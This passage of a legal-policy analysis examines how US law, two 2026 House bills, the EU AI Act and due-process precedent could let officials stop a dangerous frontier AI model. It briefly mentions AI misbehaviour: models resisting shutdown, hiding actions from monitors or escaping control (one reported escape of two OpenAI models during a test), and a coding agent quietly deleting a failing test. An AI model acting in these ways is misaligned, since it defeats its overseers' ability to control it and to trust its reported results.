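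Liability gives developers a reason to act without being told. A company that would have to pay for an attack made possible by its model might withdraw the model, and it knows more about the risk than any official. But a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The victims would also have to show that the developer was responsible for what a criminal did with its product, and any compensation would come years later.

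A court injunction is the closest substitute for an emergency order. The government brings its evidence to a judge, who decides whether to stop the model. Federal judges can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally expires within 14 days, so if a judge had granted one on the evening of 12 June, the government would have had to justify an extension by 26 June.

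The government would need a law for a judge to apply, because danger alone is not enough. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to halt unfair practices that are likely to injure consumers substantially, and it might argue that leaving a serious known flaw unrepaired is such a practice. That would also be a new use of an old law, but a judge would examine it before the model went offline.

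### A dangerous model that no statute covers

This view is hardest to defend when a company serves a plainly dangerous model to tens of millions of Americans and refuses to withdraw it. Suppose government tests show that the model reliably helps untrained people make a biological weapon, and the company disputes the tests.

Export controls would not solve this, even as the government interprets them, because a company that checks users' passports could obey an order like the one in June and keep serving domestic users. Excluding the company from federal contracts would not stop the public from using the model. The president's emergency economic powers concern foreign interests, and the Harvard Law Review notes that Congress barred their use against "informational materials".

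One existing rule comes closer. BIS noted in its 2009 opinion that Americans need a licence for any service they know will directly assist a chemical or biological weapon, anywhere in the world. Being aware of a high probability that it will do so counts as knowledge. Officials could therefore show the company evidence about a particular customer, and the company would have to cut that customer off. Those who favour holding the government to existing law want this kind of rule, because it works only if the government shares its evidence. But it helps only with customers officials have identified, and most of the danger comes from customers they haven't.

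Congress could pass a law in response to a specific emergency. In 2008, it approved the bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury sent over a draft, even though the House voted down the first version. Two weeks is fast enough for a danger that builds over months but too slow for one that arrives over a weekend.

Anyone who holds strictly that the government must stay within existing law has to accept that, in some cases, nobody could lawfully stop a model in time. Supporters can reply that such cases will be rare because few companies would defy clear evidence, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both did what the government wanted in June. But this is weaker evidence of voluntary cooperation than it seems, since Anthropic was under threat of criminal penalties and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic threatened.

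Officials are also unlikely to hold back because they lack a lawful stop power. Just Security's essay, written before the June order, predicted that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing without a plausible statute behind it. Ten days after the president disclaimed such licensing, the Commerce Department found a statute that was at least arguable, and 18 days passed without a ruling. An official who believes that people are about to die will probably do the same. If so, the lack of a stop power may lead officials to stretch old statutes further, which is the opposite of what the legal argument is meant to achieve.

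## The case for a new statute with a limited emergency power

If officials will stop a frightening model whether or not a statute clearly allows it, Congress might as well decide how they do it. Supporters want a new statute to give officials an explicit power to stop a model and to set in advance when they can use it, how long an order lasts and who reviews it. Even the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, that the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework for governing AI.

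### What supporters want

The most detailed proposal, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came from a company that soon lost its models. It compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

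Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) turned this into a set of options. Under one, a government agency could act only if the developer had not published the required reports, the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own view of the risk would not be enough. Under another, the agency would have to sue for any remedy, except in an emergency, when it could impose a provisional one that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

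The framework requires an evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer, so in June a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, would not have qualified. That rule stops a company with a financial stake from triggering a shutdown, but it also makes officials wait for an independent evaluator to confirm a flaw they can already see.

The Center for American Progress wants its proposed checks on the president to apply "regardless of the authority used", so an is-informed letter would also be subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. It defends the June order more than most critics do, conceding that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Rozenshtein asks only for "meaningful standards and a defined process" and leaves open whether the government should have the power at all.

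Amodei therefore relies mainly on outside evaluators, while the Center relies mainly on judges and legislators. Few of these people are available outside business hours, so any version of the proposal has to let officials act provisionally. Most of the difficult drafting concerns the weeks after officials act.

### The two bills

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, is a broad bill on transparency and audits with an emergency power in section 8. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu, is mainly about ensuring that models can be shut down. Lieu's office published the text of his bill as it stood on 13 July.

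| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | A "covered incident" has occurred: a model resists shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, escapes control, or unintentionally causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new under secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
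| Evidence | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A determination, with no written reasons for the company |
| Notice | Before the order, unless the danger leaves no time | None |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | No limit |
| Renewal | Any number of periods of up to 90 days, each on a new finding | None needed |
| Review inside the department | Hearing and decision within 30 days of an application; the Secretary must justify the order | Decision within five days of a petition; silence counts as refusal |
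| Court review | After a final order, in the federal trial court in Washington | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Disclosure | Congress within three days; the public sees final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress, with no deadline |
| Congressional override | None | None |
| Duty to treat like models alike | None | None |

The triggers suit different dangers. If a model reliably taught people to make a biological weapon, but only when they asked, the Commerce Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act before anyone got hurt. Homeland Security probably could not, because its power applies only after something has gone wrong.

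The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss of control very broadly, to include a model that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test to finish its task would arguably qualify, so officials could probably find a covered incident at every leading company. The main limit on their power would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

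The same bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) links the bill to the two OpenAI models that escaped in July, but they escaped during a test. A judge would probably decide that the test ended once the models reached another company's network, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt.

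The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act restricts officials less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. A model that might cause a disaster in three years presents that risk today. Judges might still require urgency because the term includes "imminent", but it would be safer for the statute to require that the harm itself be imminent.

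Another clause bars officials from counting information that the public can already find in similar form, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model. Under this clause, Anthropic could still have pointed out in its June defence that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were already known, but its argument that GPT-5.5 could find them too would have helped much less. The exception is sensible, since otherwise a developer could defend one dangerous model by pointing to another. But without a duty of equal treatment, the Secretary could stop one of five equally dangerous models and leave the other four online.

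### The June order under each bill

Homeland Security probably could not have issued the June order under the AI Kill Switch Act. Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing the model, and nobody has reported an incident that would qualify under the Act.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have needed to determine that the models could contribute to a disaster on the scale the bill specifies. Sacks's talk of a working cyber weapon suggests that officials might have made that determination. If Lutnick had skipped prior notice, he would have had to explain in writing why there was no time for it. The order would also have had to state the conditions for ending it, including any repair that would remove the danger, and Lutnick would have had to withdraw it once Anthropic met them. Those conditions would have been the biggest improvement on what happened, because for most of June nobody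 outside the government could say what would satisfy it.

If Anthropic had immediately applied for a hearing and for the order's withdrawal, Lutnick would have had until 26 June to answer the request for withdrawal and until 12 July to decide after the hearing. The provisional order would have lapsed by 19 July unless he replaced it with a final one.

But no court could have reviewed the order during its 18 days, because the bill bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If he lets the provisional order lapse, a court may never rule on it. An official acting in bad faith could keep a model offline for six weeks and then let the order expire, although he could not repeat this on the same facts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, mentions "exclusive judicial review" in Washington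 but not the delay.

There is an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly cover a company's claim that a particular order punishes its speech, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon's designation did. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims. The cruder bill is better on this point because a company could challenge a Homeland Security order in the D.C. Circuit immediately, though the bill sets no deadline or standard for the court's decision.

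### Gaps in both bills

Only the FRONTIER Act tries to close off other routes. It makes section 8 the sole means by which any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The weakness is that this limit covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. In June, Lutnick gave a different reason, the diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence. A later secretary could do the same, and the company would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

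The Center for American Progress's approach is better because its checks would depend on what an order does to a model rather than on the reason an official gives. Congress would still need an exception for ordinary export controls on foreign laboratories, perhaps limited to orders that leave American users with access to the model.

Giving the new power to the Commerce Secretary is also a problem. The Secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a blog post from the Canary Institute, points out that the Secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The consultation requirement is a weak check because the Secretary could dismiss the under secretary.

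The same post criticises the bill's early-warning provision. Licensed auditors must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent danger, but only the largest developers, roughly five companies, must hire such auditors. The Secretary is not required to act on the warning. People who favour precaution should therefore be less satisfied with the bill than its emergency language suggests.

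The AI Kill Switch Act leaves out more, including any end date, but unlike its rival, it requires the company to tell users about an order, as far as practicable, and explain how the order might affect them. That would have helped the businesses that lost access without warning in June.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Both emergency bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless they are enacted first.

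### The European power

The European Union already has a statute of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

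Oddly, the Commission needs stronger grounds to demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk than to demand a recall. It can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can demand a recall if it simply finds the measure "necessary and appropriate". EU judges would probably ask for more than that, because EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate.

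The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding in a formal decision and close the matter. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a similar bargain in June, but in a private letter.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 market surveillance regulation, which covers products such as toys and machinery. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting. If the Commerce Department had followed that rule from Friday 12 June, it could not have acted before 26 June.

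In urgent cases, the Commission can skip this step on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must then hear the provider "as soon as possible" and promptly review the measure. Neither the hearing nor the review has a fixed deadline, and the measure has no end date. The AI Act requires the Commission to write detailed procedural rules for evaluations and fines, but not for Article 93.

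A provider can challenge a binding measure in the EU's General Court before the Commission finishes its review, and can ask the judges to suspend the measure until they rule. It can also rely on equal treatment, which EU courts apply as a general principle even when a statute does not mention it. The European system has vaguer deadlines than the FRONTIER Act but gives providers quicker access to a judge.

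### What the First Amendment might require

American drafters also have to account for the courts' great suspicion of prior restraints, such as laws that forbid people to publish something until an official approves it. If models or their answers count as speech, a licensing law for AI might be a prior restraint.

The main case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that it would have licensed the film, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing procedure was unconstitutional. The Court set out three safeguards.

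- The censor must go to court within a short, specified time if it refuses a licence, and must prove that the film is unprotected.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and do no more than preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly. In an earlier Maryland case, an exhibitor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one.

In a 1971 case about customs officers seizing obscene photographs, the Court set time limits for these requirements, giving the government 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 more to complete them. The FRONTIER Act allows 45 days without any court involvement, which looks long by comparison.

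It is unclear whether *Freedman* applies. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The most helpful precedent for AI companies is an export-control case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a Ninth Circuit panel held that licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they lacked safeguards like those in *Freedman*. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Source code is also something programmers write for each other to read, which is hardly true of model weights.

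The procedure required also depends on the reason for an order. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about park event permits, the Supreme Court held that officials who are not judging the content of speech do not need to follow the *Freedman* procedure, though they still need clear standards and courts must be able to review their decisions effectively. An order issued because a model resists being shut down has nothing to do with content, but one issued because a model explains how to grow a pathogen arguably does.

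Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by adopting the safeguards anyway. Anthropic's option of a provisional order that expires unless a court upholds it already comes close to this. It would reduce safety only slightly, because the model stays offline while the judge decides. The remaining risk is that the judge rules wrongly.

### The main design choices

The proposals, the bills and the European rules leave a legislator with several choices.

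1. What happens if nobody decides. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an official who ignores a petition wins. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who does nothing eventually loses the order. The second default is better for a shutdown, because only officials control how quickly they work. It is riskier for approval before release. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that lets a developer release its model whenever government testers miss their deadline, which makes the safeguard only as strong as the testers' staffing.
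2. Who goes to court. Making the government file helps a small developer that cannot afford a lawsuit, and it forces officials to assemble their evidence early.
3. How much to stop. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or safeguards, and requires him to lift any part of an order that the danger no longer justifies. Congress could go further and require a written explanation of why a narrower order would not work.
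4. What the public sees. Under the same bill, the Secretary publishes final orders but has no duty to publish provisional ones. A short notice naming the model and the expiry date would tell users what happened without revealing how to exploit a flaw.
5. Whether to require equal treatment. Anthropic has the clearest wording, under which an agency would hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". An agency would still have to decide which capabilities are equivalent, and whether better safeguards make up for greater ability.

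### Triggers that are too vague or too precise

Sceptics can object that Congress cannot write a good trigger for the emergency power, because officials could apply a vague one to almost anything and new technology would soon make a precise one irrelevant.

The FRONTIER Act has both faults. The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgment. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the emergency power will not cover it. Anthropic proposes a threshold one-tenth as high and accepts that Congress may eventually need one based on what models can do.

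The best reply is that precision matters most in the procedure, which goes out of date slowly. A limit of 45 days will mean the same thing when today's models are obsolete. Congress can also leave the technical tests to an agency that updates them in public. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary, before he makes a final finding, to apply any relevant methods he has published. Unfortunately, it doesn't require him to publish any, so a Secretary who wants more discretion can avoid the requirement by publishing none.

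Under this reply, the decision still depends on judgement. Amodei's proposal moves much of that judgement to an outside evaluator, but "significant risk" is no clearer when an evaluator applies it. The advantage is that the evaluator would not be making the judgement right after an argument with the company's chief executive.

### Whether a statute makes emergencies routine

The other objection is that officials will use an emergency power more often once they have a set procedure for using it. The history of American emergency law partly supports this. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control such powers. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

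That law also shows why a congressional override may work less well than the Center for American Progress hopes. The law originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's agreement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions this way, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

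Congress would have more control if orders lapsed after, say, 180 days unless it voted to extend them. It could then end an order without the president's agreement by declining to extend it. A deadlocked Congress could let a truly dangerous model back online, but six months is a long time to find the votes to extend an order.

Supporters can also point out that the government restricted three models in June 2026 without such a statute. A new law need not increase that number if it makes each order harder to issue, for example by requiring written reasons, a hearing and a report to Congress. Regular testing could also reduce the number. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, suggested to Axios that the government assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter, which would find some dangers before customers depended on a model.

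The paperwork might also lead officials to make informal requests instead, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. The FRONTIER Act makes unauthorised restrictions unenforceable, but that doesn't affect requests, which are already unenforceable. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a model and send the records to the committees that receive the formal orders.

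## Whether there is time for notice and a hearing first

Both emergency bills in Congress would let officials stop a model before hearing from its developer. American courts have allowed such orders for more than a century, provided the owner gets a real hearing afterwards. The disputes have mostly been about how soon that hearing must come and what the government must show to skip an earlier one.

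### Poultry, vitamins and a racehorse

In October 1906, health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse in Chicago, saying that the meat was putrid and that they would destroy it. The company replied that the poultry would keep for three months where it was, so the city had plenty of time for a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). The justices thought lawmakers could reasonably decide not to wait, because somebody would have to guard the food in the meantime and might fail. They also relied on the owner's right to sue the inspectors afterward, when the inspectors would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

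The inspectors had also closed the whole warehouse, which usually held about $2 million of goods, until the company gave up the poultry. The Court remarked that this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The remark wasn't part of the ruling, because the company's lawyer had put the closure issue aside to get a decision on the food. But it would help an AI company whose entire model goes offline because of one kind of misuse, provided the company can separate that misuse from other uses.

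The danger was much smaller in the Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950). Nutrilite was a mixture of alfalfa, watercress, parsley, vitamins and minerals. Nobody claimed that it was harmful, but its booklet had credited it with curing or greatly helping ulcers, deafness and "worry over small things". The distributor kept revising the booklet, but officials still considered it misleading and seized shipments eleven times in four months without a hearing first. The Court allowed the seizures because each one started a lawsuit in which the owner could get a full hearing. It thought a hearing "at some stage" was enough where only property was involved.

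Justice Robert Jackson dissented, pointing out that the majority had not rejected any of the trial court's findings. That court had found that officials meant the seizures and the publicity to damage the company before any judge could rule. It had also found no emergency, since the product had been on sale for years with the agency's knowledge. A company that gets its goods back after a later hearing can't easily win back the customers it lost.

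The Court was stricter about timing in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York had suspended John Barchi, a harness racing trainer, for 15 days after a horse he trained tested positive for a drug following a 1976 race. He could have a hearing afterwards, but the law didn't say when, and the racing board then had another 30 days to decide. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing, on the word of a testing official whose work nobody had yet challenged. But the suspension was still unconstitutional, because he might well have served all 15 days before the state had to prove anything. The Court reasoned that once a suspension has begun, the trainer urgently needs a decision and the state has little reason to delay it.

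Barchi also had 16 days' warning before his suspension, and state investigators heard his side more than once in that time. The June shutdown lasted three days longer than his suspension, and Anthropic had at most part of a day's warning that officials wanted the models offline.

### The *Mathews* balance

Under the modern test, from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after a medical review. He argued that it owed him an evidentiary hearing first, and the Court ruled against him.

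The Court accepted that losing the payments could hurt Eldridge, especially since a final decision could take more than a year. It treated the length of a wrongful loss as an important part of the private interest. But if Eldridge eventually won, he would get every missed payment. The Court also thought mistakes were fairly unlikely, because disability decisions usually depend on doctors' reports, which officials can assess on paper, whereas some welfare decisions depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

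Officials can cite *Mathews* for acting before a hearing, but its support is limited. The agency had already sent Eldridge its tentative decision and reasons, and he had replied in writing. Its procedure also let people in his position see their files. The dispute was about whether he should have had a full hearing as well. A company that sees no evidence before an order takes effect gets much less than Eldridge did.

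An AI company's position differs from his in two other ways. The company has a stronger need for an early hearing, because nobody repays it for the customers it loses during a mistaken shutdown. But the government also has a stronger reason to act before a hearing, because a dangerous model left running for another month might endanger people, and another month of disability payments would not.

### When the reason is national security

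In 2001 the D.C. Circuit applied the test to a terrorist designation in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*). The State Department had designated two Iranian opposition groups as a single foreign terrorist organisation, which cut them off from any American bank account. The government argued that national security justified hearing from the groups only after it had designated them.

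The judges replied that the government was confusing what process it owed with when it owed it. Secrecy affects what process is owed, because officials can keep classified evidence from the group and show it only to a judge, but it doesn't automatically affect the timing. The judges sketched a letter that officials could have sent, telling the group that they were considering a designation, summarising the unclassified record and inviting a reply. They found it hard to see how such a letter would harm foreign policy, particularly when one group was already on the list and knew it. The court therefore required officials to share the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before a designation, unless they could show a "particularized need" to wait.

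The government also pointed out that the Secretary of State must consult two other cabinet members and notify Congress before acting. The judges gave this no weight, because telling other officials is no substitute for notifying the person who stands to lose something.

The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) extended the rule to business. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. A committee of senior officials that reviews foreign investment decided that the purchase threatened national security, and the president ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met the committee and submitted evidence, but the court thought this was "plainly not enough" because Ralls didn't know the government's concerns and couldn't address them (the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, 2014). The court required at least notice of the action, access to the unclassified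 evidence and an opportunity to rebut it (the law firm Ropes & Gray, 2014, quoting the opinion).

*Ralls* is especially useful to a company facing an export control because the D.C. Circuit decided the constitutional claim even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action. ECRA's exemption from the APA's review provisions is narrower than that bar. But the government had more time in *Ralls* than it may have in an emergency. The statute then allowed 30 days for a review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president to decide, so the government could have shared its evidence without delaying its decision.

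The newest case is the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided on 18 August. Hesai makes laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2024. That October, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately replaced it with a new one on additional grounds. Hesai saw the evidence only after the new decision was final.

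The Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments, for example by moving assets into new firms. That worry is plausible in general, but the Pentagon could not explain to the court how it applied to Hesai, which was publicly traded and already on the list. The judges contrasted the case with an earlier one in which officials seized a yacht without notice because its owner could have sailed it away.

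The Pentagon also argued that a hearing would have made no difference, because Hesai had not identified any evidence that might have changed the result. The court refused to assume this, and a company that hasn't seen the case against it can hardly know what evidence would rebut it.

But as in *NCRI*, the judges ordered the government to provide the missing process and left Hesai on the list in the meantime. A developer that won on these grounds might therefore get the evidence and a chance to reply within weeks, while its model stayed offline.

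Five weeks after *Hesai*, a different D.C. Circuit panel accepted notice after the government had acted in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, under a statute that allows this in urgent cases. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) had rejected such delayed notice for the parallel designation because officials showed no urgency. All three rulings leave room for the government to act first in a real emergency. They differ on how carefully judges should check that the emergency exists, which the full D.C. Circuit could decide if it grants Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

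### Emergency powers in other industries

These rulings set few specific deadlines, because constitutional law requires only a "prompt" hearing at a "meaningful time". Congress has set more exact deadlines for industries where officials regularly have to act before they are sure. Those below come from the aviation code, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the federal pesticide law and the Securities Exchange Act.

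| Power | Trigger | Time to a hearing or review | Limit on the order | How often officials use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending or revoking an aviation certificate | An emergency in which safety requires immediate effect | The holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and a separate board rules within 5 days of the request | The board decides the full appeal within 60 days | Routinely against pilots and operators, rarely against an aircraft model |
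| Ordering a food recall | A reasonable probability that contaminated or mislabelled food will cause serious illness or death, after the company has had a chance to recall it voluntarily | Within 2 days of the order | No fixed end, but the agency must lift or change the order if the hearing shows inadequate grounds | First used in 2018, seven years after Congress created the power |
| Suspending a pesticide before any hearing | An imminent hazard, and an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing | The manufacturer has 5 days to ask, and the hearing starts within 5 days of the request | Lapses after 90 days unless the agency starts proceedings to cancel the product | In 2024, for the first time in almost 40 years |
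| Suspending trading in a stock | The agency's opinion that the public interest and the protection of investors require it | None set by the statute | 10 business days | Often, including 379 dormant companies on one day in May 2012 |

The aviation system has the most useful feature for AI, a quick ruling on urgency alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot or an airline immediately. The pilot or airline can then ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether the order had to take effect at once. If it didn't, the Board puts the order on hold while the full appeal continues.

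The FAA can also use its powers against an entire aircraft model, which is a closer parallel to a frontier model than one pilot's licence is. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago on 25 May 1979, killing 273 people, the agency suspended the DC-10's design certificate on 6 June and restored it 37 days later. Investigators traced the crash largely to how the airline had serviced the engines, so many of the grounded planes were probably safe. But officials could not have known which ones without inspecting them, and the crash had already given them evidence of a problem.

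The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a food recall only after giving the company a chance to do it voluntarily, and nearly all companies take that chance. The agency issued its first order in April 2018, against a Las Vegas company that would not recall kratom, a herbal product, after the FDA found salmonella in it. This record suggests that a recall power works mainly as a threat. That's reassuring if the officials are right about the food, but a company that gives in to a mistaken demand never gets a hearing.

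The pesticide case shows that officials can call something an emergency even when the danger is old. In August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended DCPA, a weedkiller used on broccoli and onions, because exposure during pregnancy could disrupt a baby's thyroid hormones and harm its brain. The EPA had demanded safety data in 2013, but the manufacturer did not submit the crucial thyroid study until 2022, and the EPA took two more years to issue the order. The agency said more babies would be exposed while a hearing ran its course, but that had already been true for some time. Within weeks of the suspension, the manufacturer offered to give up its registrations, so nobody tested whether the agency had waited too long to call this an emergency.

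Trading suspensions give the company the weakest procedural rights and the firmest end date. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once got around that date by issuing one ten-day order after another, which kept Canadian Javelin's shares off the market for more than a year. An investor sued, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. Any AI statute with a time limit needs a similar rule, or the agency could avoid the limit by renewing its order.

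The June letter had none of these protections, and nobody outside the Commerce Department was responsible for checking whether it was urgent. The department allows appeals of many of its administrative decisions, but its rules set no fixed deadline for an answer, and the decision stays in force unless the official hearing the appeal agrees to suspend it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Pasquale Stanzione, the president of Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Stanzione also thought that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data and did nothing to keep young children off the service. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT almost immediately.

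Stanzione acted alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the authority's board. An order under this rule is void from the beginning unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April, nine days after Stanzione issued it. In the meantime, OpenAI's executives met the authority by video.

On 11 April the board set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted, and published the list. It included a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of these requirements and restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

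The investigation took much longer. In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of €15 million, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026, three years after the emergency order. Stopping a service for a month and imposing a large fine call for different evidence, so the annulment doesn't prove that the order was wrong. But OpenAI had changed its product long before any court ruled, so the company and the officials settled the emergency between themselves, as happened with Anthropic's June shutdown.

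The Italian procedure was still better in two respects. People other than the official who issued the order had to approve it by a fixed date, although they were his colleagues. The conditions were also public within two weeks, so other AI companies could see what the authority required. The authority has kept using the power, including against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

### The June order under other deadlines

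Suppose each of these systems had governed the letter Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, and the company's lawyers had filed every possible request on Saturday 13 June. The last row uses the 90-day deadline that Commerce Department regulations set for ordinary export licences.

| System | Event | Latest date | Days after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food recall | Hearing | 14 June | 2 |
| Aviation | Ruling on whether there was an emergency | 18 June | 6 |
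| Pesticides | Hearing begins | 18 June | 6 |
| **What happened** | **Lutnick lets trusted partners use Mythos 5** | **26 June** | **14** |
| Stock trading | Order expires | 29 June | 17 |
| **What happened** | **Lutnick withdraws the controls** | **30 June** | **18** |
| Pesticides | Final decision, if the evidence takes one day | 5 July | 23 |
| Italian data protection | Board must have met to ratify the order | 12 July | 30 |
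| Aviation | Decision on the full appeal | 12 August | 61 |
| Pesticides | Order lapses unless cancellation proceedings have begun | 10 September | 90 |
| Export licensing | Decision on a licence, or referral to the president | 11 September | 91 |

The 18-day shutdown was not especially long by these standards. Under every system except the trading suspension, officials could have kept the models offline for longer if they had won the hearings. Critics who complain mainly about the length of the shutdown are therefore making the weaker argument.

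Under three of the four American systems, Anthropic would have appeared before a decision-maker within the first week, by 18 June, and the officials would have defended their order there. Instead, according to press reports, the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, and neither side could take the dispute to anyone who had to resolve it by a particular date.

The deadlines also don't guarantee a good decision. A hearing on Sunday 14 June would have come less than 48 hours after the letter, when neither side had finished testing the flaw. Food inspectors can usually send a sample to a laboratory for an accepted salmonella test, but nobody had an accepted test for the severity of a jailbreak, so the hearing might have produced only disagreement between two groups of engineers. The aviation approach suits this situation better because it is easier to decide whether an order can wait than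 whether the model is safe.

### Applying *Mathews* to the June order

A court would first have to find that Anthropic lost something the Constitution protects. The government could cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan*, a 1904 case about imported tea, in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That holding would be a serious obstacle if the order had only stopped exports. But the order also ended Anthropic's service to American customers under existing contracts and kept some of its own engineers from working on its product. A judge would probably find a protected interest in at least one of those losses.

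On the private interest, the government would emphasise that Anthropic lost little permanently, since its other models stayed online and both affected models came back. Anthropic would reply that, unlike Eldridge, it could never recover what it lost while those models were offline. It also could not easily sue the officials, as the Chicago warehouse could have done. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongs, excludes discretionary decisions like this one. The early Supreme Court rulings support the government much less when there is no later lawsuit in which officials have to prove their case.

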